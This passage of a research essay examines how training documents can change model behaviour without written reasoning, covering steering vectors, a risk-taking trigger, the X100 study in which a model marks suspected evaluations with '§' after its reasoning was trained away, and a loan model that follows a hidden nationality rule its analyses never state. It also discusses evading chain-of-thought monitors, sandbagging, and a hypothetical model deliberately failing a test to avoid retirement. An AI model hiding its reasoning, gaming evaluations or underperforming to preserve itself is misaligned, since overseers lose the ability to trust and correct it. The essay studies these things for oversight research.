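Here h is the state at some layer before fine-tuning, h′ is the state afterwards, and v is a constant vector. Suppose v points in the direction the network uses to represent caution. Every later layer then receives a state that represents slightly more caution, so the model becomes more likely to make cautious choices and to use the word "cautious" when someone asks it to describe itself. It can do both without recalling a statement about its habits or finding a bridge entity.

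The researchers showed this in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained one version to always choose the risky option and another to always choose the safe one, without labelling the options as risky or safe. Afterwards, each version could say whether it was inclined to take risks. To see what had changed, they restricted the fine-tuning to a single layer and looked at what it added to the model's internal state at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line. For the safe version, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and several words for lowering or reducing something.

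They then skipped ordinary fine-tuning and trained only a constant vector. This worked as well or better.

Two other tasks gave the model scattered data about something identified only by a code name. In one, it saw the distances between "City 12345" and other cities and had to identify the real city. In the other, it saw inputs and outputs of a mathematical function and had to describe the function. A vector worked here too, but the researchers added it only at the code name, which is more like attaching a meaning to a name than changing the model's general inclinations. Fine-tuning every layer in the usual way mostly failed on these two tasks, so they are weaker evidence about what ordinary training does.

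The most surprising result came from a model trained to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Adding the same vector for every prompt was enough to produce this behavior, although the model then couldn't report that it had a trigger. The same vector can apparently have different effects depending on the prompt, so a habit that appears only in some situations doesn't prove that the model is looking up a rule.

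In all these tasks, the model learned from examples or data points, not from documents describing how an AI behaves, so applying the idea to such documents is an extrapolation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports part of it. The paper studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. It compared each model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, using the first few words of random web pages unrelated to the training documents as input.

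The average difference still revealed the subject of the training documents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words closest to this difference included "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference and added it back, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with instructions for baking a cake. Documents can evidently leave a constant push behind, but here the push was towards a topic, and the researchers had to amplify it to get this result.

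Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the push. Slocum and colleagues mixed in as many web pages as synthetic documents, and marked the synthetic ones with a tag, because their models otherwise brought up the false fact in unrelated conversations. The models still used the false facts where relevant, so a constant push is unlikely to be the main explanation for that use. A constant push is also less likely to explain the one-letter answers that Tice and colleagues studied, since ordinary text made up at least half of the training in every version. A push that appears only when the prompt is about AI would still fit their results.

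Documents might also change which other behaviors appear when a model is trained or told to adopt one. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The documents alone left both behaviors at or near zero. But further training the models only to explain science like Ducky also made them discourage friendships. Across three such characters and two models, the character's second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. Telling one of the models to adopt the first behavior was enough to bring out the second about half the time, and adding a vector to that model's internal states could also bring it out.

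The link also held across documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents, in which another character discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training the model on the duck style then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both. The researchers judged whole responses, so this doesn't show whether the model made the connection without writing it out.

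## Does the failure to combine facts rule out influence that is never written down?

Documents about AI can change a one-letter answer, so some trained-in descriptions evidently act without written reasoning. There is still a serious argument that most of what a description does to a model will appear in its chain of thought:

1. A model can't silently combine facts that it learned from separate documents.
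2. To act on a description, a model has to combine it with other facts, namely that the description applies to this model and that it covers the situation at hand.
3. So a description changes behavior only if the model writes these connections out, and anyone who reads the chain of thought will see them.

Suppose a model's training documents state that its developer retires any assistant that scores above 80% on a certain chemistry test. To act on this, the model has to recognize that it is one of those assistants, identify the questions it is given as that test, infer that a high score would lead to its retirement, and decide how many answers to get wrong. If Llama 3 8B can't work out where Russ's spouse was born, it's hard to see how a similar model could do all this without writing any of it down.

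The argument works fairly well for cases like this one, but much less well when the description is simple or the model has already learned most of the necessary information.

### Is "I am this model" an old fact?

The complete failure to combine facts occurs when both are new. When one was already familiar, Llama 3 8B answered about a third of the questions for which it probably knew both facts. So it matters whether a model that learns something about itself has to combine two new facts, or one new fact with one it already knew.

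An assistant such as Claude has probably learned its own name very well, from its training as an assistant and from the many web pages about it. If so, "I am Claude" is an old fact, and only the claim about Claude's behavior is new. Self-descriptions would then be more like the tests that combined an invented fact with a real one. This is an inference, because the two-hop experiments asked about people, places and things, not about the model itself.

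The order of the facts is less favorable. When Balesni and colleagues asked who created Nadia's favorite programming language, the new fact came first and the old one second. With a self-description, the old fact comes first (the model is Claude) and the new one second (Claude has the habit). In the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a fact seen only on its own almost never worked as the second step. But OLMo could often use a new fact about Tokyo's mayor when the question described the city without naming it. Claude may be familiar to the model in roughly the way Tokyo was to OLMo, as something it can reach in many ways. So a model could plausibly use a new self-description silently, though probably not reliably.

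Sometimes the model doesn't need the first step. If the instructions at the start of a conversation say that the assistant is Claude, the name is already in the text, and the model only has to recall what it learned about Claude.

The situation is usually described in the text as well. A model that has learned to flatter people can read the user's politics in the prompt, so it doesn't need to retrieve them from memory. Recent models are very good at combining facts in the prompt without writing out intermediate steps, and matching one stored description to a prompt is probably easier than retrieving two stored facts in sequence. But some descriptions aren't enough on their own. A model that has learned that it maximizes reward can't act on this until it also recalls or works out what earns reward.

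### From written rule to silent habit

Donnelly and colleagues ran an experiment using a name the model could not have already known. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.

When the model trained on the documents alone followed the rule, it usually first wrote about whether the prompt was a test and whether to add the symbol, as expected from the argument.

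The researchers then had another model remove these discussions from a set of responses and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. They also trained it to prefer answers with the symbol on test questions and answers without it in ordinary conversations. The table shows how often the final model used the symbol, depending on what was in the prompt.

| Type of prompt | No name given | Told it is an X100 | Told it is an X100 under evaluation | Told it is an X100 not under evaluation |
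|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 60.6% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

With the X100 prompt, the model used the symbol in nearly every answer to the exam questions, but its reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question only 17% of the time, so it usually followed the rule without writing down why. One sentence saying that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the symbol, so the model wasn't just responding to the format of the questions.

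The later training reinforced the symbol directly, but the experiment still shows that a habit can begin with written reasoning about a description and continue after training has removed most of that reasoning. Someone who read the model's reasoning only at the end of training would see few signs of where the habit came from.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the symbol from the network's internal states, using three kinds of method built on the original Qwen model. They scored each method by how often it ranked a response with the symbol above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Just before the model began to reason, the best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. These predictions were better than guessing but far from reliable. Brauer and colleagues recovered hidden computation much more reliably, but from easier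 tasks.

### Three routes from a description to an action

A description learned in training can affect what a model does in at least three ways:

- **Written recall.** The model writes down the description, or part of it, and reasons from there.
- **Silent inference.** The model retrieves the description while it is answering and combines it with other information inside the network.
- **A changed disposition.** Training has already altered how the model tends to respond, so it has no need to retrieve the description when it answers.

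The failure to combine facts limits only silent inference. A model that reasons in writing can avoid it by writing down the intermediate answer, such as "Hay", and continuing from there. A changed disposition doesn't depend on the lookups that fail. If fine-tuning adds a constant push toward caution, as in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the model can choose the cautious option without retrieving any statement about itself.

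Training on separate documents can give a model a disposition even though it doesn't seem to join arbitrary pairs of facts. If training on its own had joined the two facts in the Russ and Hay experiment, Llama would have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, and it didn't. But a disposition doesn't have to be a joined pair of facts. Thousands of documents in which AI systems behave cautiously all make cautious continuations more likely, and this can carry over to prompts that resemble them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues found such an effect even on questions for which they had written no matching documents.

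It is hard to tell silent inference from a changed disposition by looking at answers, as with the flattery in Anthropic's document-trained models.

Researchers could separate the two by training a model on documents about an assistant with an invented name, doing no further training, and then telling the model in the prompt that it is that assistant. If its immediate answers changed only when the prompt gave it that name, the model would have to be using the name to retrieve the description. The X100 experiment comes fairly close. On one set of multiple-choice safety questions, adding the name raised use of the symbol from 0.5% to 18.9%. But the later training on the symbol makes it hard to say how much of that increase comes from the documents.

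Silent inference gets harder with each additional step, whereas a disposition can affect every answer a model gives, no matter how little the model can work out in one forward pass. However, a disposition is unlikely to produce a detailed new plan by itself.

### Does written reasoning report what influenced the model?

Even when a model reasons in writing, a reader learns of an influence only if the model mentions it. That reader is often another AI model. AISI describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

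*Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary study of this problem. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B act as a loan officer. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write out its analysis and then recommend approving or rejecting a $5,000 loan.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning. They labeled every Canadian application "approve" and every American one "reject", and gave the model up to 2 points for a recommendation that matched the label and up to 1 more for using the right format and giving a valid answer. The reward did not depend on what the analysis said, so the model had no incentive to hide its reasons.

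The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations matched the applicant's nationality about 99.5% of the time, but its analysis never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, usually while summarizing the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

Two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both applicants were 65-year-old men who spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and recommended approval, but it warned of financial strain for the American and recommended rejection. Either analysis would look fairly normal on its own.

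The researchers also tested whether the written analysis affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, left the analysis unchanged, and had the model give a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model therefore relied heavily on what it had written, even though nationality had determined what it wrote.

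A commenter on the study offered a less reassuring interpretation. The model may decide as soon as it reads the nationality, write an analysis to justify that decision, and then take its recommendation from the analysis because that is easier than ignoring it. In a follow-up, one of the researchers let the model continue its analysis after the nationality had changed. Only 75% of the recommendations then stayed the same, and in one example the model added a sentence that reversed its conclusion. The model can evidently return to the rule when it can continue writing, which makes the written analysis look less important than the 85% figure suggests.

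The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, including ones a loan officer could reasonably mention, such as education and occupation. The model still rarely gave these as reasons when they determined its decisions. The main exception was net income, which had often come up in its responses before training. Even then, the explanation could be misleading. When the rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model's responses described small surpluses as worrying and small deficits as insignificant. An automated judge counted this as using net income in the reasoning because it assessed each response separately and so missed the inconsistency.

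This study trained the model with rewards instead of descriptions, which could make a large difference. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already produces. If the model never gives nationality as a reason, training has no such explanation to strengthen. Documents that describe a habit give the model words for it, and both the X100 model and Anthropic's document-trained models used such words in their reasoning. A habit learned from descriptions may therefore be more likely to appear in written reasoning than one learned from rewards alone.

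The loan study is also limited because it used one small chat model, whose earlier training may have made it less likely to report its own bias by nationality. The rule also took only one step to apply, so the model had no need to write it out. The study is good evidence that written reasoning can omit a simple influence, but it doesn't show that written reasoning can omit a complicated one.

Models trained to reason before answering seem to report more of what influences them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied openly available reasoning models that had been influenced by misleading hints in the prompt.

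In 11.8% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint neither in their reasoning nor in their answer. When they acknowledged it in their reasoning, they left it out of their answer 55.4% of the time, so a monitor needs to see the reasoning as well. However, these hints were in the prompt, which probably makes them easier to mention than something the models learned in training.

A drop in how often models mention something doesn't show that it has stopped affecting them. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The question may prompt a model to recognize a test, so these figures don't show how often Opus 4.6 had noticed during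 the interaction.

### Are two-hop questions a good model of dangerous reasoning?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the best-known case for treating written reasoning as a safety opportunity. They distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model needs the text as working memory when a task is hard enough. It may also write out its reasoning on easier tasks, but training could change that tendency. For example, a penalty for long reasoning might teach a model to skip steps.

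This case for oversight rests on the number of steps a network can take in one pass, not on the failure with Russ and Hay. Llama 3 8B failed there even though it has enough layers for two lookups. The failure seems to come from how the model stores new facts, which different training might fix. The limit on steps is more basic, but it varies with the model's design. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a standard transformer can solve only a restricted class of problems without written reasoning, but they say it's unclear how much this matters in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

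Models are also getting better at reasoning through several steps without writing them down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra answered every question correctly on a lookup task with up to ten steps, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, though the test didn't involve newly trained facts. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs might let models reason at length without writing, and looped transformers may be one such design.

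Korbak and Balesni, who also led the work on two-hop questions, warn there against using such questions to judge whether oversight will work. Safety researchers worry about reasoning such as finding flaws in a reward system to exploit, or working out how an evaluation operates in order to appear well behaved. The relevant facts might be in the prompt, or the model might have learned them much better than it learned trivia. In either case, a failure on two-hop trivia would understate what the model can do silently.

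Two-hop tests could also overstate how well a model can plan without writing. Planning to deceive an evaluator probably takes far more than two steps, so a model that answers two-hop questions perfectly might still need to write out such a plan. The tests can help explain why facts fail to combine, but they can't show how much of a dangerous plan would be visible in a model's written reasoning, so Balesni and colleagues favor testing agents directly.

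### Which influences are likely to be visible?

Long inferences from new facts are the most likely to appear in writing. In the chemistry test example, the model has to combine a recently learned policy with several other facts and then plan its answers. Each new fact may be hard to use silently, and each additional step uses more of the network's depth. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* supports part of this, finding that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor and that reading them works better than watching actions alone.

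But a model that needs to write out its reasoning may not do so openly. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, who linked perplexity to unwritten reasoning, also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the network.

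Models are less likely to write down short inferences, especially ones that use familiar facts. If a model knows its own name and has learned that it favors its developer's products, it may need only one more step to choose between two brands. A disposition requires even less reasoning, so documents that make a model slightly more cautious or agreeable could affect thousands of answers without adding a step for it to write down. Korbak and colleagues note that some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning, particularly as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

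Comparing many answers can still reveal such influences. The loan model's individual analyses looked reasonable, but counting approvals by nationality would have exposed the rule. A bank would probably think to check nationality, but a developer that trains a model on millions of documents may not know which habits those documents describe, and so may not know what to count.
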